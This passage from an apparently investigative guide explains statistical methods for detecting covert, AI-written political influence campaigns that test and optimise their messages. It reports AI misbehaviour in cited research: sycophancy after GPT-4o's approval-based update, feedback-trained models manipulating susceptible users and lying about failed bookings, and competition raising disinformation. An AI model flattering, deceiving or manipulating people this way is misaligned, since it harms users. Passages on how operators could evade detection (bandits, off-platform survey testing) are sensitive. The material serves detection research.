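| 3 | Angry | 95 words | Cyclist | Police figures | Asks readers to share |

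Posts 1 and 2 differ in only one important way, so they could be two versions of a message being tested against each other. An operator would learn little from comparing either with post 3, because they differ in several ways and any of these could explain the extra replies.

Persuasion research offers other features to record. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each message from 0 (absent) to 2 (dominant) on its use of logic, emotion and authority. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements built on different principles, including authority, consensus and scarcity. In the invented campaign, those three might appear as "traffic engineers oppose the charge", "most of your neighbors are voting no" and "only three days left to stop it".

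Some features are much harder to rate consistently than others. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), research assistants rated 617 campaign videos. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was above 0.8 for the race and gender of the main speaker but only about 0.2 for how "pushy" the video was. Several people should therefore rate a feature like tone, and an apparent test that depends on one person's sense of tone is weak evidence.

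### Signs that somebody designed the variation

In a hypothetical test, the operator publishes 1,000 warnings about side streets each week. Half end by asking readers what they think, and the other half end by asking them to vote no. A careful test like this should leave several detectable traces.

#### One difference at a time

The operator changes only the ending, so any difference in replies must come from it. To look for such a test, the investigator counts how many pairs of posts in a group differ in exactly one recorded feature. In a perfect test of two versions, about half the pairs would differ in one feature and the rest would match completely. If five yes-or-no features varied independently, with each answer equally common, about 16% of pairs would differ in exactly one.

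Real writing is less tidy than that, so ordinary residents' posts on the same point make a better baseline. The investigator can draw the same number of these posts at random 1,000 times, recount the pairs, and see how often a draw matches the campaign's figure. If fewer than 50 draws match, the result is significant at the usual 5% level. But a language model working from a single prompt also writes uniformly, so a significant result alone doesn't show that the operator wanted to compare messages.

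Operators may also change several features at once, which some services let political campaigns do, according to Tactical Tech, an organization that studies how technology affects society. An operator who wants to test tone and evidence together needs posts of four kinds: calm with statistics, calm without statistics, angry with statistics, and angry without statistics. Real residents' angry posts probably contain fewer statistics than their calm ones. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a table with those expected if two features were unrelated, can show whether tone and statistics are linked in this way in the residents' posts but not in the campaign's.

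Some operators won't isolate features at all. Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports that experiments with significant changes succeed 25% more often, and an operator who only wants more replies doesn't need to know why one message did better than another.

#### Similar audiences

In a fair test, both versions go to similar audiences. To check this, the investigator can compare where and when each version appeared and whom the accounts were replying to. If 200 of the 500 posts with a question and 210 of the 500 posts with a request to vote went to parents, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 8, so any difference between the audiences is probably small. If the counts were 400 and 100, the operator would probably be personalizing the messages.

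The interval is more useful here than a significance test. With only 20 posts of each version, even a large difference in audience could fail to reach significance, and an investigator might conclude that the test was fair when there was too little data to tell.

#### An even start

Most simple tests begin by giving each version an equal share of posts. If the operator's software picks one of two versions at random for each post, 1,000 posts should split into about 500 of each, give or take 16. A split of 520 to 480 is unremarkable, but one as uneven as 580 to 420 would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

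A split can also be more even than chance would make it. In some of the surveys that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed, the testing company favored whichever ads were furthest from their target number of viewers. They found that this balanced the ads across time better than chance would have. Random choice gives exactly 500 posts of each version in only 2.5% of weeks, so several such weeks in a row suggest that software is keeping count. But the software could be alternating versions only to avoid repetition.

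An uneven initial split between versions doesn't rule out a test, because random assignment can fail. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reports signs of faulty random assignment in 22% of its headline tests, which the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. A scholar had earlier reported that the versions in some tests received uneven numbers of views. The suspected cause was a server that stored and reused copies of pages. An investigator who can get view counts should check the split of views as well as the split of posts.

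#### A clear end

A fixed-length test stops on a particular date. *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (Cleveland, 2021), for example, reports that the newspaper shows half its readers one headline and half another for about half an hour. An investigator can find the stopping date by measuring how much each version's share changed after every possible date and choosing the date with the biggest change.

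Because this search picks out the biggest change, it will find a change even in random data. The investigator shuffles the days into a random order many times and repeats the search each time to see how big a change chance alone produces. Shuffling whole days is safer than shuffling single posts, since accounts often post in batches. One sudden stop could have many causes, but six tests that each stop after exactly seven days would be hard to explain without a schedule.

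### When posts concentrate on the winner

After a test, the operator should use the better version more. In this invented example, the version that ends with a question draws more replies, and its share grows for five weeks:

| Week | Posts ending with a question | Posts asking for a vote | Share of the better version | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 2 | 580 | 420 | 58% | 0.98 bits |
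| 3 | 690 | 310 | 69% | 0.89 bits |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 5 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0.47 bits |

Entropy measures how evenly the campaign spreads its posts. For two versions with shares s and 1 − s, the formula is:

entropy = −s × log₂(s) − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)

An even split between two versions gives 1 bit, and using only one version gives 0. In week five, the 90/10 split gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. With more versions, the sum includes a term for each, so four equally used versions start at 2 bits.

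Entropy is a poor early warning because it changes little at first. In the second week, the better version's share rose by 8 percentage points, but entropy fell by only 0.02 bits. Entropy is more useful for comparing tests with many versions, where no single version's share describes the whole distribution.

The more posts there are, the sooner the shift can be distinguished from chance. With 1,000 posts a week, 58% is already five standard errors above an even split. With 100 posts, it is only 1.6 standard errors above, so the investigator would have to wait for the 69% in week three.

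Entropy would fall in the same way if the campaign had concentrated on the worse version, so the investigator has to check whether the version that drew more replies in the first week later gained share. One success could be luck, so it helps to look at many tests. If each outcome were a coin flip, the early leader would gain share in at least 11 of 12 tests only about 0.3% of the time. Even a result like that doesn't prove that the replies caused the shift. The next sections describe tests for causation.

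### Other ways to get the same curve

Genuine supporters can produce this curve by copying each other. Suppose residents write all the posts, each reply to a post inspires the same number of copies the next week, and posts that end with a question draw one and a half times as many replies as the others. If half the posts end with a question in the first week, that share would rise to 60, 69, 77 and then 84% over the next four weeks, although nobody has run a test or compared the two endings. It therefore matters to repeat the analysis on only those accounts with direct evidence of common control.

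Moderation can produce the curve even if the operator never changes anything. Suppose the accounts post 500 of each version every week, but the platform's spam filter gradually gets better at detecting the request to vote. If the filter removes none of the posts with that request in the first week, then 28%, 55%, 75% and 89% over the next four weeks, the remaining posts will have exactly the shares in the table. Counting the deleted posts too corrects for this, but usually requires the platform's records.

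Ranking misleads researchers who collect posts from a feed or from search results sorted by popularity. Platforms tend to show people more of what others have responded to, so the more popular version of a message will fill more of the sample each week even if the accounts keep publishing both versions equally often. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting all of the accounts' posts in the order they were published.

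The platform's ranking can also mislead the operator. If a post gets an early reply by luck, the platform may show it to more people, who add more replies. An operator who counts replies per post and ignores views could then pick the wrong version. The investigator should look for a shift toward the version that seemed to win on the operator's figures, even if better figures would have favored the other.

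### How many views a test needs

A test has to show each version of a message to enough people, which limits what an operator can learn and gives the investigator something to look for. The formula used earlier to compare ads gives the number of views each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. In the table, the weaker version always has a reply rate of 2.0%. The last column assumes a hypothetical campaign that posts each version 500 times a week and gets 50 views per post, or 25,000 weekly views of each version.

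| Reply rate of the better version | Views needed for each version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 315,000 | 13 weeks |
| 2.2% | 80,600 | 3 weeks |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 4 days |
| 3.0% | 3,800 | 1 day |
| 4.0% | 1,100 | 8 hours |

Halving the difference between two versions roughly quadruples the number of views needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the difference squared. In the last weeks before a vote, an operator could detect that one version gets 25% more replies than another, but not 5% more.

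Views of the same post aren't fully independent, because one reply often provokes another. With 50 views per post, even a correlation of 0.01 between viewers of the same post means an operator needs about 49% more views, or 20,600 per version instead of 13,800. Testing more versions also requires more views. Four versions make six possible comparisons, and a standard correction for the extra chances of a false result raises the requirement from 13,800 to about 21,300 views per version, or 85,000 in total.

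But operators don't have to meet a scientist's standard of proof. With only 1,250 views of each version, a reply rate of 2.0% would produce about 25 replies and 2.5% about 31. An operator who picked the version with more replies would choose the better one about 80% of the time, using less than a tenth of the views in the table, and would lose only a few replies by choosing wrong. An investigator can therefore use the formula to judge how reliable a campaign's conclusions are, but shouldn't dismiss a suspected test just because it was too small.

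#### How a bandit changes the numbers

A bandit algorithm favors the version that is ahead while the test is still running. With an even split, telling a 2.0% reply rate from a 2.5% one takes about 27,600 views, and the operator loses about 69 replies by showing the weaker version 13,800 times. If a bandit instead gives the weaker version 5% of views throughout, as epsilon-greedy does with two versions and a 10% share for exploration, reaching the same certainty takes about 131,000 views. Only about 6,500 of them go to the weaker version, so the operator loses about 33 replies.

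The bandit is slower to reach a firm conclusion, but it uses the weaker version less during the test. It removes two of the marks above that an investigator could look for. The even start may last only a few hours, and the test has no end date because a small share of posts keeps using the weaker version. That continued use is also a clue, since a person who had chosen a winner would probably drop the loser.

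### What campaigns gain by testing

Testing helps only if messages differ in how well they work. Hewitt and colleagues measured these differences using all 146 relevant experiments that 51 Democratic and left-leaning American campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate or how favorably they viewed the candidate. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, but the other four analyzed the data independently and had the right to publish whatever they found.

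In the 2018 races, the average ad shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 1.4 points. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the 1.4 figure. The average effect was 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, with a standard deviation of 0.3. So it was common for an ad to be 50% more or less effective than the average.

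Neither academic theories nor campaign professionals' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ads would work better. The team checked features such as anger, testimonials and new facts. There were 39 opportunities for a feature to work consistently across elections, and this happened only once. Pushier ads made people view the candidate more favorably in both 2020 contexts, but had no consistent effect on vote choice. Investigators and operators therefore can't judge which of two versions works better just by reading them, so covert campaigns have the same reason to test as open ones.

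Testing can bring large gains for a well-funded campaign. In simulations of an American Senate race, the best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $5 million then gained about 15,000 votes on top of the 25,000 it would have won without testing. With $1 million, it gained only about 1,600 on top of 5,000. The simulations assume that an ad costs $15,000 to make. They also assume that ads keep the same relative strengths outside the survey, which nobody has properly tested.

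A language model can write new versions at almost no cost, so a covert operator could try far more of them. The operator would still need an audience to find the best one. The simulated gains came from showing the winning ad to many voters, so a campaign whose posts reach few real people would gain little from even a perfect test.

### Why covert campaigns will often test for clicks

An operator who wants to change votes can't test messages on a live audience by measuring changed votes, because the effects are much too small to see. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the effect of an ad in the field is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey, or roughly 0.015 percentage points for the 2020 races below the presidency. In an evenly divided election, telling an average ad from one that is 50% better by how viewers voted would require about 700 million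 viewers for each ad, twice the population of the United States.

Likes and clicks are far more common than changed votes, they arrive within minutes, and the platform counts them for free. Even campaigns that operate openly seem to favor easy measures. *Testing, Testing* (2023) examined 68 A/B tests from 39 case studies of American digital politics and found that most concerned fundraising or engagement, often through emails and websites. The firms published these case studies partly to advertise themselves, so they may have chosen tests with impressive figures, such as money raised.

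Operators can get around the problem by using surveys, where the effects are larger, to test how messages change opinions, and then posting only the most effective ones. This kind of testing is widely available. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. A covert operator who tested this way would leave evidence with the survey company but none on the platform, where the accounts would post the winning version from the first day.

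### Tests that outsiders have found

Outsiders have detected tests on a large scale when the testing software exposed them. Optimizely's software used to send a website's entire test plan to every visitor's browser, including the versions, the groups of visitors meant to see each one and often the names staff had given the tests. Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes a program that visited the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016 and collected these plans. It found about 51,000 experiments on 3,306 sites.

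Some of the tests changed the political slant of the news. For one article, the conservative site PJ Media tested a headline reporting that a judge would let families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sue a gun maker, and another that read "Second Amendment Under Assault by Sandy Hook Judge". Reisman identified 17 news sites that had tested headlines. This is probably an undercount, because the program visited only homepages and some sites used their own testing code.

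Many of the "experiments" weren't experiments. Web developers had used the software to fix broken links, and one test was called "delete me". So even a complete test plan written by the operator can overstate how much testing took place. Shan Jiang, John Martin and Christo Wilson also investigated website tests from the outside in *Who's the guinea pig?* (2019), which *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) cites.

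Without such a leak, an outsider can still study headline tests by repeatedly saving copies of a homepage, as Cleveland did with the front page of the New York Times. According to ProPublica's *Breaking the Black Box*, the Times openly puts winning headlines on its homepage, and staff push back against ones they find misleading. A losing headline may therefore survive because an editor rejected the one that got more clicks, and a covert operator could likewise keep a losing message for a client who dislikes the winner.

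Headline tests are much easier to study than covert posts. Two headlines that link to the same article are obviously versions of each other, so nobody has to group them by meaning. The website's software assigns each visitor to a version, and an auditor can reload the page as a new visitor. A covert post appears once, from one account, in one discussion. An investigator can't reload it to see what somebody else would have seen, and can't know which other version the operator would have posted there.

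Archives of political ads give outsiders a partial view of message testing. In Meta's library, they can find texts from one advertiser that differ in a single phrase and see which the advertiser spent more on, but not how many people clicked. Advertisers test variants routinely, so finding some is not a sign of deception.

Uneven views in an ad archive don't necessarily reflect the advertiser's choice, either. Meta's delivery software shows each ad to people who are likely to respond to it, so two texts can reach different audiences even when the advertiser has set up an A/B test. If one text gets more views, the cause may be Meta's software learning rather than anything the advertiser did. This problem doesn't arise with covert accounts that post without buying ads, but no archive records their spending, their views or even the fact that they share an owner.

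## Measuring change in what the accounts say

An investigator can count variants only after identifying them. An operator who retrains a model, or lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, may change the posts in ways nobody planned as a test. The accounts might flatter people more, or start claiming to be nurses. To notice such changes, the investigator has to track many features of the posts over time, and then estimate how much they would have changed anyway.

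### Choosing what to measure

Software can count some features directly, such as length, emoji and links. Identifying topic, stance, flattery, emotional appeal and persuasive tactics requires judgment, so a language model usually labels every post.

Jaidka and Ahmed labeled the Zurich experiment's comments this way. Their scheme records whether a comment concedes something, whether it disagrees, and which of six kinds of authority it claims, including credentials, personal experience and outside sources. It also covers eight cognitive biases, which were the hardest to define. Two people checked 400 of the model's first bias labels and found repeated mistakes, such as flagging a comment for a bias when it only described that bias in someone else. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the model agreed with the two checkers 95% and 96% of the time. Those figures are probably a little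 high, because the researchers had used the same examples to rewrite the instructions. For emotional appeals, agreement with one checker was only 86%.

Labeling errors do less harm to a study of drift if they stay constant. A model that misses a tenth of all flattery every week will still show roughly the right trend. But if the company behind the labeling model updates it in week four, the labels may change suddenly even though the posts haven't. It is safer to use an open-weight model that nobody will update, and to label all the weeks together, in random order and with the dates removed.

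The investigator should also list the features before looking at any results. Comparing seven features over nine pairs of consecutive weeks takes 63 tests, and about three of those will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Comparing two periods

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that suits this job, although they built it to check whether companies that host language models have quietly altered them. It uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If nothing has changed, two posts from different weeks should resemble each other as much as two posts from the same week do:

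MMD = average similarity within week A + average similarity within week B − 2 × average similarity between the weeks

The investigator chooses how to score similarity. In the simplest version, two posts score 1 if they have the same label and 0 if they don't. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the labels' shares, as *AgentProv* (2026) shows in a similar audit of AI services. Here is an invented example with 100 posts from each week:

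| Tone | Week 1 | Week 5 | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Angry | 30% | 55% | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Joking | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| MMD | | | | 0.1050 |

To test whether chance could produce an MMD of 0.105, the investigator pools the 200 posts, randomly splits them into two groups of 100, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this thousands of times. The MMD between the random groups averages about 0.013, and fewer than one split in 1,000 reaches 0.105.

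Posts by the same account tend to resemble each other, so shuffling single posts can make the result look more certain than it is. A better method is to keep each account's posts for a week together and toss a coin for each account to decide whether to swap its two weeks.

The size of the change matters as well as its statistical significance. With all 4,200 of the invented campaign's weekly posts, a shift of three percentage points in tone would easily pass the test but might mean very little.

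Numerical measures such as post length don't need labels. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), software for monitoring commercial models commonly compares them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For length, the test compares the share of posts shorter than 20 words in each week, then 21, then 22 and so on, and uses the largest difference.

### Finding the date of a change

The MMD compares two periods that the investigator has already chosen. To find when a feature changed, the investigator can use a cumulative sum, which adds up how far each day was from the overall average:

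S(t) = (x₁ − average) + (x₂ − average) + … + (xₜ − average)

Suppose this is the percentage of a campaign's posts that flatter the reader over ten days, with an average of 15%:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with flattery (%) | 10 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 21 |
| Distance from average | −5 | −3 | −4 | −6 | −2 | +3 | +5 | +4 | +2 | +6 |
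| Running total S | −5 | −8 | −12 | −18 | −20 | −17 | −12 | −8 | −6 | 0 |

The running total is furthest from zero on day 5, so the best estimate is that the change came between days 5 and 6. Shuffling the days shows how often a total this large would arise by chance. The total can reach 20 in either direction only if the five lowest days all come first or all come last, which happens in 0.8% of random orders.

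A gradual rise can look the same. If flattery had risen by two points every day, the running total would also have been furthest from zero on day 5. The investigator should therefore check whether a step fits the data better than a straight line does. For the data in the table, the squared errors add up to 20 for a step from 11% to 19% and 44 for the best straight line. The step fits better, but a gradual rise is hard to rule out with only ten days of data.

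Once the investigator has one date, they can run the same search separately on the days before and after it. If length, emoji and flattery all jump on the same day in all 200 accounts, the operator has probably changed something the accounts share.

### Subtracting ordinary change

A comparison group of genuine accounts shows how much the conversation itself moved. Suppose that, in the week the lorry hit the cyclist, the share of the invented campaign's posts that warned about danger rose from 25% to 40%, while among residents who honestly oppose the charge it rose from 20% to 29%:

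excess drift = (40 − 25) − (29 − 20) = 6 percentage points

More than half of the apparent change disappears. Whether the remaining 6 points reflect a real difference depends mostly on how many residents the investigator has found. With 400 of the residents' posts from each week, the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 12, so the true excess could be zero. With 2,000 posts from each week, the interval narrows to between 3 and 9.

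The subtraction assumes that the campaign would have changed as the residents did if the operator had changed nothing. To make that plausible, the investigator should pick residents who resembled the campaign's accounts beforehand in stance, location, posting frequency and choice of arguments, and check that the two groups' measurements rose and fell together in earlier weeks. The investigator can also treat random groups of genuine residents as if they were the campaign. If many of those groups also show an excess of 6 points, the result is weak.

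Residents who closely resemble the campaign's accounts are also likely to read the accounts' posts and may borrow their arguments. Subtracting the change in what these residents say would then remove some of the change that the investigator is looking for. Using opponents of a similar charge in another city would avoid this problem, but they wouldn't have heard about the cyclist. Running both comparisons is worthwhile, and an excess that appears in only one is suspect.

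Human comparison groups also can't show how AI accounts would have changed if left alone. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had groups of 30 AI agents discuss eight claims with no campaign present. The groups' average opinion still drifted on some claims, by up to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the spread of opinions shrank on every claim. Covert accounts that read and answer each other might converge in the same way without anybody optimizing them.

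### Other causes of drift

| Cause | What it is likely to change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| News | Topics and emotions, among genuine accounts too | Use a comparison group, and repeat the test without posts that mention the event |
| New operators | Working hours, spelling habits and favorite phrases, often in one batch of accounts | See whether logins or posting hours changed on the same date |
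| A new commercial model | The style of every account that uses it | Look for the same change in unrelated accounts known to use that model |
| Platform ranking | Which posts the accounts see and answer | Analyze replies separately from posts the accounts started themselves |
| Moderation | Which posts survive, and which words operators avoid | Include deleted posts, and compare the date with changes in the platform's rules |

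Commercial models change often enough that a model update is a plausible cause of a change in what the accounts say. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Their method can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, so many of these changes may have been too small to show in public posts.

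*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions some bigger changes. xAI's Grok ran on X with altered instructions in three incidents in 2025, and infrastructure faults degraded up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The faults at Anthropic went undetected for weeks, so an investigator can't rely on a company's release notes to rule out such changes as a cause.

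### Drift in real operations

Researchers were tracking changes in covert campaigns before language models could write them. In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish state-backed accounts' posts from those of ordinary Americans, and retrained and retested them every month. The data included 7.2 million posts from about 8,000 Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan accounts between late 2015 and 2019, according to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*. The features included timing, word count and whether a post linked to a news site.

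The classifiers worked well across campaigns and periods. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that mass production leaves a distinctive signal that investigators can follow from month to month, even when the accounts change. But Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020) explains that the combination of features that identified a campaign shifted over time. The method also needed recent examples of known activity to learn from.

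An investigator can use that weakness to measure drift. A classifier trained on a campaign's January posts should get worse at recognizing its later posts as the campaign changes. If the classifier also gets worse at recognizing ordinary users' posts, the whole conversation has probably changed.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines 22,889 articles from before and after a clearer break at DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia. The site mostly copied articles from right-leaning outlets until September 20, 2023, and after that generally had AI rewrite them. After the switch, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, articles from the AI period were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

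A search for change points would have found that date easily, and the operators did cause the change, but it is not evidence of learning from an audience. The site had adopted a cheaper way to produce articles, which would have changed its output even if nobody had read them.

### What training on approval does to a model

The best-documented guess about how a campaign's model will change if it is trained on audience reactions comes from ChatGPT, a product with no covert purpose. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

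According to OpenAI's early explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thought this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

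Anyone measuring flattery would have seen it jump and then fall back within a week. OpenAI missed the change before launch because none of its tests checked for flattery, even though it had far better access than any investigator of a covert campaign will have. Its standard evaluations looked good and the users in its A/B test liked the new model, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

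In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Both models usually became more popular. In nine of ten comparisons, they also became more likely to mislead or inflame, even though they were instructed to be truthful. In the most striking result, one model's disinformation on social media rose by 189%.

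One model's disinformation rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while the other's fell from 7.8% to 5.5% on the same task. More falsehood is therefore a possible sign of training on approval, but an investigator can't count on finding it. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the use of a simulated audience is a less serious weakness, at least for sales.

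Changes this small take many posts to detect. In the election task, the share of the first model's messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.2%. By the formula used earlier for advertisements, an investigator would need about 4,000 posts from each period, nearly everything the invented campaign publishes in a week, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Someone would also have to check the facts in the posts. In one case the trained model changed a death toll from 78 to 80, which no measure of style or emotion would detect.

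### Why averages can hide the change

A model can learn to treat a few people very differently while its average behavior hardly changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small open-weight model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognize those users from their background and encourage their harmful habits, while it kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

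Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior, and the assistant still behaved well with users who didn't give those cues.

If 5% of a covert campaign's replies are manipulative, and training raises this to 85% for the most susceptible 2% of recipients, the overall rate rises only to 6.6%. An investigator who samples replies at random would need about 3,300 from before training and 3,300 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but perhaps only ten from each period if they already knew who the susceptible recipients were and sampled only replies to them.

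Such a list won't be available, but recipients' earlier posts can help. Investigators can group people by what the account could have read about them before it replied, such as signs of loneliness or anger at the city council, and run the MMD test within each group. To rule out chance findings, it is best to search for the affected group in half the data and confirm the result in the other half. If the campaign's 4,200 weekly posts were all replies, about 84 a week would go to the susceptible 2%, which is enough to confirm a change as large as this one.

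Blocking one bad tactic can lead a model to learn another. In a different setting, Williams and colleagues found that a model learned to tell users a failed booking had succeeded. When they used a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of traveling. An investigator who measured only false statements would have concluded that the manipulation had ended.

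### Putting standard questions to accounts that answer

Some covert accounts reply to whoever writes to them, so an investigator can ask them the same questions in March and in May and compare the answers. This avoids much of the trouble caused by changing topics. Gao and colleagues designed their test for this situation. They used 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, or about 250 per version of the model. They scored two answers to the same prompt as similar if the texts matched at many positions.

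When a host had compressed a model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its output, the test detected the change 77% of the time in the median case. It detected fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples more than half the time. Fine-tuning on computer code changed how the model continued passages from Wikipedia, so a campaign's retraining might show up even in answers on unrelated topics such as cooking. The test always detected a swap to a different model, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three swaps in four.

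Small changes are harder to detect. In the comparison by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, Gao's test ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their own method reached 92%, but it requires the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. The method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues requires only the answers, but the tester has to turn the model's randomness down to its minimum. A stranger writing to an account on a social platform can't see those probabilities or control the randomness.

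Two other tests work from ordinary text, provided the investigator knows which model the accounts are supposed to be running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer to each question, and the questions can be natural, which would attract less suspicion. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the expected model had written it. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That could help catch an operator who is testing a retrained model in a tenth of conversations.

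A negative result from any of these tests is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from text written by compressed versions of it did no better than chance. Detecting a change doesn't show that the operator retrained a model, because an edited prompt or a new note in an agent's memory would also change the answers.

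#### Memory and personalization

All these tests assume that each question starts a fresh conversation. A covert account may remember that the same person asked the same thing in March, and answer differently for that reason alone. If the investigator uses a new profile each time, the account may tailor its answer to that profile. The best compromise is to prepare many similar profiles in advance, choose at random which to use in March and which in May, and use each only once.

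Even this may miss behavior that appears only with certain people. OpenAI found that users' stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's flattery worse, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved normally with 98% of its users. The investigator would have to repeat the questions with several kinds of profile. With five kinds, that would take 1,250 answers in March and another 1,250 in May.

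#### Ethical limits

Questions like these deceive whoever runs the account, who may be a real person the investigator has wrongly suspected. Questions posted in public also mislead everyone else in the discussion. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the Zurich experiment exposed a gap in research ethics, which focuses on individual consent and pays little attention to harm to a community. They suggest that future rules might require researchers to consult the community. A university team should at least get ethical approval, ask the forum's moderators, and avoid inventing traumas or professions for its profiles.

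Asking questions can also change the campaign. In the invented operation's first week, 315 of its posts drew an outside reply. An investigator who publicly replied to 250 different posts with questions could nearly double the operator's reward signal, and would teach the campaign to write more posts like the ones that received questions.

It is often better to use questions that real users have already asked. Over several months, many residents will have asked the accounts where they got their figures or how they would pay for better buses. These questions won't match exactly, so the comparison will be noisier, but it requires no deception.

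## Testing whether the changes follow the audience's responses

The decisive test for live optimization is whether later messages depended on how people responded to earlier ones (response-dependence), because drift shows only that a campaign changed.

### The basic model

The usual tool is a regression, a formula that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things fixed. For the invented campaign against the congestion charge, the investigator could fit this formula to each argument, week by week:

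later share = usual share + b × earlier reward + c × earlier share + d × residents' later share + e × earlier reach

The later share is the percentage of posts that use the argument in a given week. The earlier reward is the argument's reply rate the week before, as the operator would have seen it. The number b measures response-dependence. If b is 2, a reply rate that is 4 percentage points higher one week is followed by a share that is 8 points higher the next.

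The other terms account for innocent reasons for a change. The usual share is a separate constant for each account and argument, because some accounts always talk about traffic. The earlier share allows for habits that last from week to week. The residents' later share is how much genuine opponents of the charge used the argument in the same week, which accounts for the effect of the news. Earlier reach is the number of views, included because the platform may have shown one argument to more people than another.

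### A worked example

In this invented example, the investigator collects 1,000 posts from weeks after the danger argument did about as well as usual, and 1,000 from weeks after it did unusually well. The argument appears in 50% of the first group and 58% of the second. The investigator then needs to test whether chance could explain the gap.

If the weeks didn't really differ, the best estimate of the argument's share would come from all 2,000 posts together, which gives 54%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance gap between two such groups, is then:

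√(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.022

Dividing the gap of 0.08 by the standard error gives a z-score of about 3.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 3,000 tries. With only 100 posts in each group, the standard error would rise to 0.070 and z would fall to about 1.1, so chance alone would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time.

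Both calculations treat every post as a separate piece of evidence. But suppose the operator's model writes posts in batches of 20, and posts from the same batch tend to use the same argument, with a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction multiplies the variance by:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error grows by a factor of 1.7, the square root of 2.9, so z falls from 3.6 to about 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. The 1,000 posts in each group carry as much information as 345 independent ones.

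If the operator sets the mix of arguments once a week, ten weeks of data contain only about ten decisions, however many posts the accounts publish, so comparing whole weeks is safer. With five weeks after good results and five after ordinary ones, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. If the results had no effect on the mix, the chance that the argument's share would be higher in all five weeks of one group than in any week of the other is 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

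### Separating the replies from the news

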